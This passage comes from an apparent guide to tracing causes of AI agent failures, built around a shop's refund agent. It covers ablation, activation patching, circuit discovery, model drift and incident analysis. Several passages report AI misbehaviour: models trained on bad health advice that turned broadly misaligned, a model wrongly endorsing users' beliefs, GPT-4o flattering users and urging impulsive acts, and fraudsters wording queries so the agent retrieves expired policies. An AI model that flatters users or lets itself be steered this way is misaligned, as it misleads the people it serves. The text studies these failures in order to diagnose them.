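The reruns showed that the retrieval tool raised the chance of Tuesday's refund from 20% to 60%, but they didn't show what the model did with the expired policy after reading it. If the shop runs the model on computers it controls, an engineer can look for a cause inside the network, such as an attention head.

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and a block of artificial neurons. Both produce numbers called activations and add them to a running total that later layers use as input. The model uses the final total to calculate a score for every possible next word, and words with higher scores are more probable.

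### Removing a part or replacing its activations

To ablate a head, the engineer runs the model on Tuesday's text, replaces the head's activations with zeros or with their average over many texts, and measures how much the score of "refund" changes relative to "refuse".

Activation patching uses activations from a second text instead. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. The model continues with "Paris".
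2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in". The model continues with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum text again, but at one layer and one word, insert the activation saved from the Eiffel Tower text.

If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Vig and colleagues adapted the method from causal mediation analysis in 2020. In the refund case, the second text could be Tuesday's conversation with the expired policy replaced by the current one.

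These tests need no repeated sampling, because the model assigns almost the same probabilities each time it reads the same text. But the agent still picks its words partly at random, so if a patch lowers the probability of "refund" from 0.60 to 0.20, PN is between 0.67 and 1, as it was for the reruns. The uncertainty disappears only if the agent always picks the most probable word. In that case, a patch that changes the word shows that this output depended on the activation.

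### A head that matters in every conversation but not on average

Researchers usually average a part's effect over many prompts. Suppose the engineer ablates one head in ten conversations and finds that it had been changing the score of "refund" like this:

| Conversations | Effect of the head on the score |
|---|---|
| Five with an expired policy | +2.1 each |
| Five with a current policy | −1.9 each |
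| Average of all ten | +0.1 |

On average, the head has little effect on the score. But Tuesday's policy had expired, so the head raised the score by 2.1. If "refund" and "refuse" were the only options and "refund" had a probability of 0.60, ablating the head would lower that probability to about 0.16. The average absolute effect is 2.0, which would draw attention to the head but not show whether it raised or lowered the score on Tuesday.

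A circuit is a group of a model's parts that together perform a task. Researchers usually find one by averaging each part's score over many examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this method assumes the model handles every example in the same way.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how well such circuits describe single prompts. For 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, they identified each example's circuit, the tenth of the network that mattered most to it. Parts that recurred in at least half of the examples made up 88.6% of a typical example's circuit when the parts were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, but only 3.9% when they were individual neurons.

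The 88.6% is less useful than it looks, because the larger parts seem to matter for almost everything. Ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy on a task nearly as much as ablating that task's own circuit, and the difference averaged 0.7 percentage points. The result also depended on the scoring method. The circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped less than the circuits that one method found for two different tasks.

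The circuit behind an output can depend even on the wording of the prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) studied how GPT-2, a small model, chooses between singular and plural verbs. The model's circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence pattern, with almost no overlap. In one case, the researchers patched a circuit from one sentence to encourage plural verbs in another, and the model favored singular verbs instead. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco and Rohr, 2026) likewise found distinct clusters of circuits for what had looked like a single task.

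An engineer could avoid averages by looking for the circuit behind Tuesday's output alone. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) did this for multiple-choice exam questions and found that 1.3% of a model's connections could reproduce about 60% of its behavior on a question. But scores from a single prompt are noisy. On a simpler task, circuits of 1,000 connections reproduced less than half of the model's behavior when derived from single prompts, and about 65% when derived from averages over the dataset. The shop faced the same trade-off between specificity and noise when it narrowed its reference population to conversations like Tuesday's.

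### Tracing bad answers to learned features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once.

At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used about two million such features to study a model that had been trained to give inaccurate health information and had begun to behave badly on other subjects too. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. Ablating two million features one by one would take too long, so they estimated each feature's effect on an answer:

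attribution = −(change in loss per unit of activation) × (activation − average activation)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. Suppose a feature is 3 units above its average and each unit lowers the loss of the bad answer by 0.5. Its attribution is 1.5, so resetting the feature to its average would make the bad answer about 4.5 times less likely. If its attribution for the good answer is 0.2, the difference is 1.3. The estimate is poor if the effect of each unit changes a lot between the feature's average and its actual level.

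Dupre la Tour and Mossing took the 100 features with the largest average difference and tested them by steering, or turning a feature up or down while the model writes. They suppressed each feature in the misaligned model, boosted it in a well-behaved one and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. Many of the features had larger effects than randomly chosen ones. The researchers repeated the experiment with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The same feature, associated with provocative, extreme language, ranked first in both experiments. Boosting it increased misalignment by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%.

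This is good evidence of what causes such answers in general, but weaker evidence about any one of them, because the researchers averaged the attributions over many pairs and did the steering on new answers. For single cases, the formula has one advantage over steering alone, which is that it gives a score of zero to a feature that could have produced the bad answer but was no more active than usual. Steering would make that feature look like a cause.

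A bad answer may also come from something missing. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features that became less active after training on bad advice and finds that they were causally linked to good behavior.

Attribution graphs are designed to explain a model's output on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers make them. They train a more interpretable substitute for parts of the model, then draw links from the words of the prompt through the active features to the output. Each link's strength is the activation at its source multiplied by the weight of the connection, and the researchers drop the weak links. Anthropic has tried using these graphs to assess a model's alignment. Wu and Barez object that the substitutes often fail to reproduce the original activations, so a graph may show a route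 that the original model didn't use. Engineers should therefore confirm any important link by ablation or patching in the original model.

### Why did the agent ask?

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, came closer to testing individual outputs. They gave a simple agent requests such as "ship the draft addressed to Sam". The agent often asked which draft the user meant, even when only one matched. For each of five models, the researchers found a direction in its activations that separated episodes in which it asked from those in which it acted. They then took new episodes in which the model had needlessly asked, and changed only the activation's value along that direction, just before the model replied.

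This turned 72% to 100% of the questions into actions, depending on the model. Random directions did so in at most one of 74 episodes. The models always picked the most probable word, so each change shows the effect of the intervention in that particular episode.

However, the high rates come from pushing the value well past what is typical when the model acts. Setting it to the typical value changed 12% to 20% of the episodes in four of the models and 75% in the fifth. The random controls used only this milder setting, so the fair comparison for most of the models is 12% to 20% against zero. For most episodes, then, the experiment showed that changing this value can prevent the question, but not that an ordinary difference in the value had produced it.

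### When other parts make up for the loss

An ablation can also miss a real cause. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2 because later parts of the model make up the other 0.3. Researchers call this self-repair. If the later parts made up all of the 0.5, the output would stay the same and the head would appear to have done nothing.

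This resembles preemption, and the solution is similar. The engineer can remove the head while holding the later parts at their original values, much as Halpern's definition holds other facts fixed. The score then falls by the full 0.5. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) asks whether responsibility belongs to the original part or to those that compensate for its loss. For a past output, it seems right to name the original part, because the others compensated only after someone removed it. Preventing the next failure requires addressing the original part and those that can compensate for it.

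The direction of a patch matters for the same reason. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studied sentences in which GPT-2 has to name the right one of two people. Inserting one head's normal activations into a run on an altered sentence raised the right name's score by 2.575. Inserting the altered activations into a normal run lowered it by only 0.294, because the head contributes less when the rest of the network is working normally. The first test comes closer to measuring whether the head is sufficient, and the second whether it is necessary. Other heads have almost no effect in the first test and a clear one in the second, because they work only in combination.

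Some backup heads show up only when researchers remove whole groups of heads. One had an effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 after Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the main heads. A large model has too many groups to test them all, so an engineer can rarely be sure they have found every backup.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that other parts take over when one is removed. Suppose one part adds 3 to the score of "refund", and a later part always subtracts two-thirds of whatever the first one adds. Removing the first part also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 1 instead of 3, even though the later part still follows the same rule. In four models that judged whether statements were true, 68 of the 81 later parts tested responded in proportion to the signal from the main parts, and 52 of those 68 counteracted it. The explanation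 is convincing for that task, but the researchers tested it on only one other.

### What should replace the original activation?

Ablation requires a baseline, which is the value that replaces the original activation. Ahmad and colleagues show that common choices remove very different amounts of the signal. Suppose a head's activation was 10 with Tuesday's expired policy and would have been 6 with the current one. The midpoint is 8, and the dose is the distance from it in units of half the difference:

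| Replacement value | Dose | What happens to the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 10, as on Tuesday | 1 | Nothing |
| 8, the midpoint | 0 | It disappears |
| 6, as with the current policy | −1 | It reverses |
| 0 | −4 | It reverses at four times the strength |

Zero is the most extreme replacement for the activation here, even though it sounds neutral. The average over many texts may be no better, because it may not be near 8. For Tuesday's refund, 6 is the natural baseline, since the shop wants to know what the agent would have done with the current policy. The choice of baseline sometimes matters little. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated their experiments with averages instead of zeros.

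Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, raise the related objection that patching can create combinations of activations that never occur naturally. Suppose all the natural combinations of two activations lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside. The model may then produce the expected answer by a route it never normally uses, and the engineer will take that answer as confirmation.

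Grant and colleagues don't conclude that patching is useless, since an unnatural value is harmless if later layers ignore the unnatural part. They also trained an intervention to stay closer to natural activations without losing accuracy, though they call this only a first step. The objection applies more to large pushes, such as the stronger setting in the experiment with the needless questions, than to a patch from a nearly identical conversation.

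### From an internal cause to a fix

An edit inside the model can work even if it isn't made where the problem began, just as a corrected step in a rerun can. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, looked for the attention heads that make a model truthful. They chose the 16 of its 1,024 heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones, and optimized an edit to them. The edit worked about as well as retraining across all the layers. But edits to 16 random heads were often just as good, and editing a single head was just as good for 5 of the 24 heads picked at random.

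Internal measurements can still rule out a fix. In four of the five models that Zavattari and colleagues studied, the activations correctly represented the request as clear even when the model asked a needless question. The researchers altered this representation in two models, and it made almost no difference. Better detection of ambiguity would therefore probably not help those four models. It might help the fifth, which asked its needless questions when its activations were closer to the boundary between clear and ambiguous.

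Knowing which layers controlled the decision was less useful for retraining. Retraining only those layers worked reliably in one model. In the other four, it mostly failed, and in two models it left an agent that almost never asked, even when it should have. Retraining every layer of those four models met all the researchers' criteria in 9 of 10 runs.

Zavattari and colleagues first planned to study a different failure, in which agents asked a question, received the answer and asked again. This happened in 45% to 67% of episodes. Before looking inside the models, the researchers checked the agents' input and found that the software left out the question the agent had already asked. When the software included it, the failure disappeared in both models they tested.

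The shop's engineer might trace Tuesday's refund to a head that carried the return deadline from the expired policy to the decision. That head would be a cause of the refund even though it was working correctly. Disabling it could make the agent ignore current deadlines as well, so the shop should delete the expired policy instead.

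## What if the system has changed since the evidence was gathered?

Once the shop deletes its expired policies, the failure rates of 6% and 2% no longer apply to its agent, because they come from conversations in which the search could still return an expired policy. Tuesday's refund came before the deletion, so the deletion doesn't affect whether the rates apply to it, but the agent may have changed between the coin-toss experiment and the refund without anyone at the shop noticing. Statisticians call it non-stationarity when the rates or causal relations behind the evidence change over time.

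### What can change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes to deployed AI systems into layers. Companies retrain or compress the model itself. They also change the instructions, safety filters and search tools around it, and the amount of computation each answer may use. A company's chatbot can also differ from the version it offers to programmers under the same name. Users and attackers change too. Each kind of change breaks a different assumption needed to apply the earlier evidence.

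| What changes | Example at the shop | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider swaps in a newer model | Tuesday's agent responds to an expired policy as the agent in the experiment did |
| Instructions | The shop tells the agent to be generous | The tool has the same effect whatever else the agent reads |
| Tools and documents | Someone adds last year's policies to the search index | "The tool" means the same thing in the experiment and in the incident |
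| Serving software | The provider shortens the model's reasoning to save money | The same model name means the same behaviour |
| Users | More customers dispute invoices | The mix of conversations is the same |
| Attackers | Fraudsters learn which phrases bring up old policies | One conversation doesn't affect the next |

Attackers can make even a coin-toss experiment's results out of date. A fraudster may need weeks to discover that quoting an old policy number makes the search return that policy. An experiment that ended before that discovery would understate the harm the tool does now. If the shop blocks that wording, the fraudster will look for another that works, so the success rate of such attacks before the block is a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

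### A different mix or a different mechanism

The mix of cases can shift a lot. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) cites a September 2025 OpenAI analysis, which found that 70% of consumer ChatGPT use was unrelated to work and that this share had risen quickly over the previous year.

The shop can correct for a shift like this. In the earlier example, the tool raised the rate of bad refunds from 2% to 42% in the 10% of conversations with ambiguous order records, and left it at 2% in the rest. Suppose the shop then buys a competitor with untidy records, and the share of conversations with ambiguous records rises to 30%. If the agent handles each kind of record as before, the rate with the tool is 0.3 × 42% + 0.7 × 2%, or 14%. The rate without the tool is still 2%, so the relative risk rises from 3 to 7, and the lower bound on the probability of necessity (PN) rises from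 0.67 to 0.86.

*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) applies the same reasoning to a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York, where people are older on average. The formula weights the result for each age group, z, by that group's share of New York's population:

rate in New York = Σ (rate in group z in Los Angeles) × (share of group z in New York)

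This works only if the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities. *External Validity* (2015) calls an effect directly transportable when it is the same in both populations and needs no adjustment. In the shop's case, the effect within each kind of record is directly transportable. If the shop knows that Tuesday's record was ambiguous, the lower bound on PN is 0.95, no matter how common ambiguous records have become.

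Reweighting can't correct for a change in how the agent handles a given record. Suppose the overall rate of bad refunds with the tool has halved, from 6% to 3%. That could be because ambiguous records fell to 2.5% of conversations, or because a model update cut the rate of bad refunds in those conversations from 42% to 12%. If Tuesday's record was ambiguous, the lower bound on PN is 0.95 in the first case and 0.83 in the second. The shop can't estimate the 12% from the old conversations, so it would have to collect new ones.

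### How two versions can invent a cause

Suppose the shop releases the tool in stages, turning it on in a random 10% of conversations in May and a random 90% in June. Each month has 1,000 conversations. Between the two months, the provider updates the model, and bad refunds rise from 1% to 5% of conversations, whether or not the tool is on.

| | Bad refunds with the tool | Bad refunds without it |
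|---|---|---|
| May, old model | 1 of 100 | 9 of 900 |
| June, new model | 45 of 900 | 5 of 100 |
| Both months | 46 of 1,000 (4.6%) | 14 of 1,000 (1.4%) |

The tool made no difference to the failure rate in either month, but an analyst who pools the two months gets a relative risk of 3.3 and concludes that PN is at least 0.70. The model version is a confounder, because most conversations with the tool took place under the worse version. Randomising within each month didn't prevent this, since the share of conversations with the tool changed at the same time as the model.

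Pooling can also hide a real cause. Suppose the tool doubles the rate of bad refunds in both months, from 5% to 10% under the old model and from 1% to 2% under the new one. With the same shares, the pooled rates are 2.8% with the tool and 4.6% without it, so the tool appears to prevent bad refunds.

The remedy is to compare conversations within each version and then combine the comparisons. Epidemiologists often use a formula named after Mantel and Haenszel:

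RR = Σ (a × n₀ / N) / Σ (b × n₁ / N)

For each version, a and b are the numbers of failures with and without the tool, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of conversations with and without it, and N is the total number of conversations. For the figures in the table, the top and bottom are both 0.9 + 4.5, so the relative risk is 1, as it should be. The formula assumes that the relative risk is the same under every version, though the failure rates may differ. It doesn't work if the tool and the new model were introduced on the same day, because then neither version has conversations both with and without the tool.

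### How much drift can the bound survive?

Often the shop has only an old relative risk and no new data. It can then ask how much the relative risk might have shrunk since the experiment. If it has shrunk by a factor of at most k, the current relative risk is at least RR/k, and:

PN ≥ 1 − k/RR

| Largest shrinkage (k) | Lower bound when RR was 3 | Lower bound when RR was 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 0.67 | 0.95 |
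| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.86 |

The second column covers all conversations, and the third covers only those with ambiguous records. Strong evidence about a narrow group can therefore remain useful after much more drift than weak evidence about everyone can. If the relative risk has grown since the experiment, the old lower bound still holds.

A change unrelated to the tool can shrink the relative risk. If a new model raises the rate of bad refunds by two percentage points both with and without the tool, the rates become 8% and 4%. The tool still adds four points, but the relative risk falls to 2 and the lower bound to 0.50, because a larger share of the failures would have happened anyway.

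The arithmetic for drift is the same as for selection bias, and the factors multiply. If selection may have inflated the relative risk by a factor of 1.5 and drift may have shrunk it by another factor of 1.5, k is 2.25 and the lower bound falls to 0.25. Sampling error also lowers the bound. With 1,000 conversations of each kind, the measured relative risk could be as low as 1.8, and a k of 1.5 would then give a lower bound of 0.17.

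The formula is simple, but an investigator still has to choose k. Measurements of hosted models give some idea of what is plausible.

### How much do hosted models drift?

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, gave the same dated version of GPT-4.1 identical tasks in September 2025 and September 2026. In each task, the model read a start-up's pitch and decided how much to invest. Only the founder's name (with matching pronouns) and university varied. Facchini sent 5,400 requests each time and measured nine effects, such as how much more the model invested in founders from elite universities.

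As a group, the nine effects had changed more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005). The elite premium fell to about four-fifths of its earlier size, and a premium for French names over white American ones disappeared. Neither change was significant on its own in the stricter of two tests, which accounted for the small number of names (36). When Facchini repeated the tasks five weeks later, none of the nine effects had changed detectably.

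These results suggest that no single k suits a whole model. If the tool added only four-fifths of the original four points to the rate of bad refunds, the relative risk would be 2.6 and the lower bound on PN would be 0.62. If the tool's effect disappeared, as the French premium did, the lower bound would be 0.

Models can change much more when their names aren't tied to a fixed version. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 under one such name in October 2025 and compared the results with another group's from August. In August, harmful behaviours such as encouraging delusions were about ten times as common as helpful ones such as pushing back. By October, the helpful ones were more common. The results for ChatGPT-4o hardly changed.

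A model with fixed weights can still change in one respect and not in others. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a hosted model in which one component of a bias halved between June and August while a related one stayed the same. The model had also begun to reason before every answer, up from 59% of the time. The paper concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", since customers can't hold constant the software that runs the model.

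The best evidence on how often hosted models change comes from continuous monitoring. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) checked 189 endpoints (each one model from one provider) hourly for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Rates differed by provider, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) followed 53 mostly cheap endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, which works out at about 2.4 per endpoint per year. A provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model twice the size.

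### Keeping the versions apart

The shop can't compare conversations within a version unless it knows which version handled each one. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends that programmers request a fixed version of a model, rather than a name that points to whichever version is latest, and record that version with every run. *MOSS* (2026), a system for monitoring search and recommendations, uses a language model as a judge and saves the judge's identity with each run's date and scores. The shop should also record the agent's instructions, its settings and the state of the search index.

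This information is hard to recover later. In 2025, Facchini's software didn't save the name of the model that answered each request. Facchini had to rely on the program's code and the providers' billing records, and the GPT-4.1 usage records from that month were no longer available.

A log can only contain the version name that the provider supplies. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered dated or numbered versions, but none gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering a request was the one in the provider's published safety tests. The name deepseek-chat covered ten releases in 19 months.

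Randomised releases can separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the model version. The shop can assign each at random, independently of the other, so that every combination occurs in the same week. It can also leave the tool off in a small random share of conversations after the full release, which keeps the comparison up to date. The drawback is that some customers get the worse version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies treat a model update like a new version of any other software they depend on, and test it before adopting it. Neither randomising nor testing first works when the provider changes the model for everyone at once.

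If the model version that handled Tuesday's conversation still exists, engineers can rerun the conversation on it. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents and keeps old versions available. Most providers offer much less. Facchini tested four models in 2025, and by the following year providers had retired two and a host had withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice. Even if the model is preserved, other parts of the system may have changed, so engineers still need to check that restored runs match the original.

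When a model has been retired, its successor is a poor substitute for investigating an old failure. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its 2026 successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An engineer who reran an old incident on the successor would find the same bias, but mainly in the decision about whom to fund rather than how much to give.

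### Finding the date of a change

Change-point detection looks for the moment when a series of measurements starts to behave differently. Every hour, Chauvin and colleagues sent each model the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first words of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the program compared the average of 24 hourly readings with the average of the next 24. It reported a change only if the difference between the averages passed a fixed threshold and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

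At GPT-4.1's prices, this method costs about 14 cents a year. In laboratory tests it could detect a single step of further training, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach supplied the probabilities it needs. Their later method uses only the replies. It looks for prompts where two words are almost tied as the most likely first word of the reply, because even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

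Once the shop has a date, it can split its data at that date and rely on the later part. But the alarm doesn't show what changed. A single training step might not affect refunds, and a new policy document could matter a lot without changing how the model responds to "x".

Even if the shop detects no change, the system may have changed. Suppose that since a model update, 12 of 200 conversations with the tool and 4 of 200 without it have led to bad refunds. The rates are still 6% and 2%, but the 95% interval for the current relative risk runs from just under 1 to about 9, so the tool's effect may have disappeared.

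*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends that anyone who reports no change also report how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan first measures the noise by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model. The test's settings also affect what it detects. In Kaplan's experiments, when a small model trained partly on harmful medical advice reasoned before answering, it seemed unaffected until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew.

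### Using the changes as evidence

Causal discovery programs try to infer a causal graph from data, mainly by testing which variables are still related when others are held fixed. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) explains that many of these programs assume causal relations never change. If the relations do change, two unrelated things that both increased after an update can look like cause and effect.

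*Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (2019) presents a method called CD-NOD, which adds the date or version to the data as an extra variable. This removes some false links and uses drift as evidence of which way the real links run, because the process that produces a cause usually changes independently of the process that turns the cause into an effect.

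Suppose expired policies turn up in 4% of searches in May and 8% in June. In both months, 75% of the conversations with an expired policy end in a bad refund, compared with 2% of the others.

| | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that return an expired policy | 4% | 8% |
| Bad refunds, given an expired policy | 75% | 75% |
| Bad refunds overall | 4.9% | 7.8% |
| Expired policy, given a bad refund | 61% | 77% |

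If expired policies cause bad refunds, only one thing needs to have changed, which is how often the search returned an expired policy. If bad refunds caused the search results, two things must have changed together: the rate of bad refunds and the share of them with an expired policy. The first explanation is simpler and more plausible. The order of events already settles this case, but the same reasoning can help when two measurements have no clear order.

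*Evaluating Temporal Observation-Based Causal Discovery Techniques Applied to Road Driver Behaviour* (2023) points out that CD-NOD can detect changes in the strength of a causal link but not links that appear, disappear or reverse. This is a serious limitation for AI agents because a new tool or instruction can easily add a link. CD-NOD also finds only what causes failures in general, so the shop would still have to work out what happened on Tuesday.

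### Explaining a rise in failures

Suppose the tool was on throughout, but the share of conversations with a bad refund rose from 6% to 14%. The share with ambiguous records rose from 10% to 20%, and the rate of bad refunds in those conversations rose from 42% to 62%. How much of the overall rise came from each change?

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, answer such questions with Shapley values, which average each change's effect over the possible orders of the changes. The rate would have risen by 4 points if only the mix had changed, and by 2 if only the agent's handling of ambiguous records had changed. Together the changes added 8 points, because the agent's worse handling now affects twice as many conversations.

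| Order of the changes | Added by the mix | Added by the handling |
|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 4 points | 4 points |
| Handling first | 6 points | 2 points |
| Average | 5 points | 3 points |

Real systems have too many variables for such a table. Zhang and colleagues therefore train classifiers to distinguish old cases from new ones, and use the results to reweight the old cases to resemble what they would be if only some of the changes had happened. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) had already used causal graphs and Shapley values to explain changes in data. Zhang and colleagues explain changes in a model's performance instead, since many changes in data don't affect performance.

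Their method needs a correct causal graph with every variable observed. They give an example in which two different graphs fit the same fall in performance but attribute it to different changes, so the data alone can't show which change was responsible. The method also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of case in the new data must have been possible in the old. If the updated agent can issue store credit and the old one couldn't, reweighting the old conversations can't show the effect of store credit.

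The result explains a change in a rate, not a single refund. To come closer to explaining Tuesday's refund, the shop could treat all the changes together as the candidate cause. The relative risk is 14/6, so the probability that the old system would not have issued a bad refund in that case is at least 0.57, provided nothing else changed at the same time.

### A method for shifting agent logs

Agent logs come from many tasks, settings and conditions, and these differences can create false links between a step and a failure. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), who are not the group that developed *DoVer*, present a method designed for this problem in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*. The method looks first for the agent responsible for a failed run and then for the decisive step.

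The program looks for the agent by drawing a graph of which steps used the output of which others, then reversing all the arrows. Ma and colleagues argue that causes of poor performance run against the flow of information, but their own example suggests that they run with it. One agent collects bad data and passes it to a second, whose analysis then fails, so the arrow from the first agent to the second already points from cause to effect. Reversing the arrows is a sensible way to search backwards from a failure, but it doesn't produce a causal graph.

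The program next estimates each agent's Shapley value, as a measure of its importance to the team, and predicts how the run would have ended if that agent had performed normally. An agent's score is:

Shapley value × (predicted outcome − actual outcome)

The predictions come from a simulation, and the program uses a threshold for success to rule out agents whose correction wouldn't have made the run succeed.

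To find the step, the program goes through four stages, which Ma and colleagues call CDC-MAS:

1. It describes each step by its technical difficulty, its interactions with other agents, its timing and the consistency of its text. A neural network also summarises the task, settings and conditions of the whole run as a list of numbers, the context vector.
2. It tests which of these features are still related when the context vector is held fixed, and links those that are.
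3. It gives each link a direction, using the context vector as a stand-in for confounders that nobody recorded.
4. It estimates each step's effect on the failure by multiplying the strengths of the links along each path and adding up the paths, with an adjustment for context.

The final ranking combines this effect with the predicted benefit of correcting the step and a measure of confidence.

The context vector plays roughly the same role as the date or version in CD-NOD. Ma and colleagues state that with enough data their method finds the true graph, but only if the context vector captures all the relevant context. The shop would need this assumption most after a provider's silent update, but it is also weakest then, because the update may leave no clear trace in the log.

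The method was tested on Who&When, the benchmark of 184 failed runs, and compared with three ways of asking GPT-4o to read the log.

| | Teams assembled by software | Teams designed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Right agent, best GPT-4o reading | 54.3% | 55.2% |
| Right agent, Ma and colleagues | 48.5% | 56.8% |
| Right step, best GPT-4o reading | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Right step, Ma and colleagues | 36.2% | 18.2% |

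By their own figures, Ma and colleagues' method lost by about six points on the first measure, although they write that it beat the alternatives on every measure. The improvement in finding the step is larger. On a second benchmark, TRAIL, the method found the step in 44.6% of information-searching tasks, against an average of 24.8% for other methods, and in 14.3% of coding tasks, against 10.5%.

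When the researchers removed the context vector, accuracy at finding the step fell from 36.2% to 22.3% for the teams assembled by software. Removing any other part lowered accuracy less. This is the most direct evidence that adjusting for context helps, but it is weak. The researchers set aside only a tenth of the benchmark for testing, which would be about 13 of these runs, so the drop amounts to about two runs, averaged over five repeats. The test also did not include a model that changed over time.

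The repairs are more persuasive evidence. In 50 failed runs, GPT-4o rewrote the step that the method had identified as the cause, and the agents continued from there. They succeeded 37.8% of the time, compared with 15.4% without a repair and 18.3% after a random repair. The random repairs show that making just any change isn't enough, but a helpful correction doesn't prove that the failure began at the corrected step.

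### Failures that are rarer than updates

Suppose the shop's agent sometimes sends one customer's address to another, in 3 of every 10,000 conversations with the tool and 1 of every 10,000 without it. To see 60 such failures with the tool and 20 without it, as in the experiment on refunds, the shop would need 200,000 conversations of each kind. At 1,000 conversations a day, that takes 400 days. If models change at random times, on average 0.86 times a year as in the hourly monitoring, the chance that the model stays the same for that long is about 39%. The chance that the whole system stays the same is even smaller, because the shop also changes its instructions and documents.

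If the shop updates its agent every week, each version handles 7,000 conversations. If the tool is on in half of them, the shop should expect about one failure a week with the tool and one every three weeks without it. A week with no failures in the 3,500 conversations without the tool would prove little, because the true failure rate without it could still be as high as 8.6 in 10,000, nearly three times the rate with the tool.

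The shop could combine data from many weeks with the Mantel–Haenszel formula, assuming that the relative risk stays the same from version to version. With so few failures per version, it couldn't test that assumption. Reruns are better if the shop has preserved the version that failed. A failure that is rare across all conversations may be common in reruns from the saved state just before it happened, so an engineer might collect enough cases in an afternoon.

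The shop can also study an event that leads to the failure and happens more often. Stale records, for example, appeared in one in ten conversations with the tool and never without it, so a week of logs is enough to check whether that is still true. The shop then needs older data, and an allowance for drift, only for the link from a stale record to a bad refund. In the older data, the relative risk for that link was 21. Even if it has since fallen to a third of that, PN for a bad refund that followed a stale record is at least 0.86.

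## How have investigators attributed causes in real AI incidents?

If the shop deletes its expired policies on Wednesday and issues fewer bad refunds on Thursday, it is natural to conclude that the expired policies caused the bad refunds. Companies that run AI systems often reason this way because customer complaints force them to act before anyone can run an experiment. Four published investigations from 2025 and 2026 relied on this kind of evidence to very different degrees.

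### Improvement after a fix

The shop normally pays about 20 bad refunds a day, but by chance alone the worst day in a month will have about 30. If the shop changes something after that day, it should expect about 20 the next day, a fall of a third, even if the change did nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The number may also fall because something else changed on the same day, or because customers complain less once they hear about a fix.

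A fall in the failure rate much larger than the normal variation is better evidence, especially if the failures began when the suspected cause appeared and stopped when it disappeared. Suppose bad refunds drop from 6% to 2% when the shop turns the retrieval tool off, and nothing else changes. This evidence is as good as the coin-toss experiment's, and the probability of necessity (PN) for Tuesday's refund is again at least 0.67. But a fix can also prevent failures without affecting their cause, as can a corrected step in a rerun.

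### One update, several suspects

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

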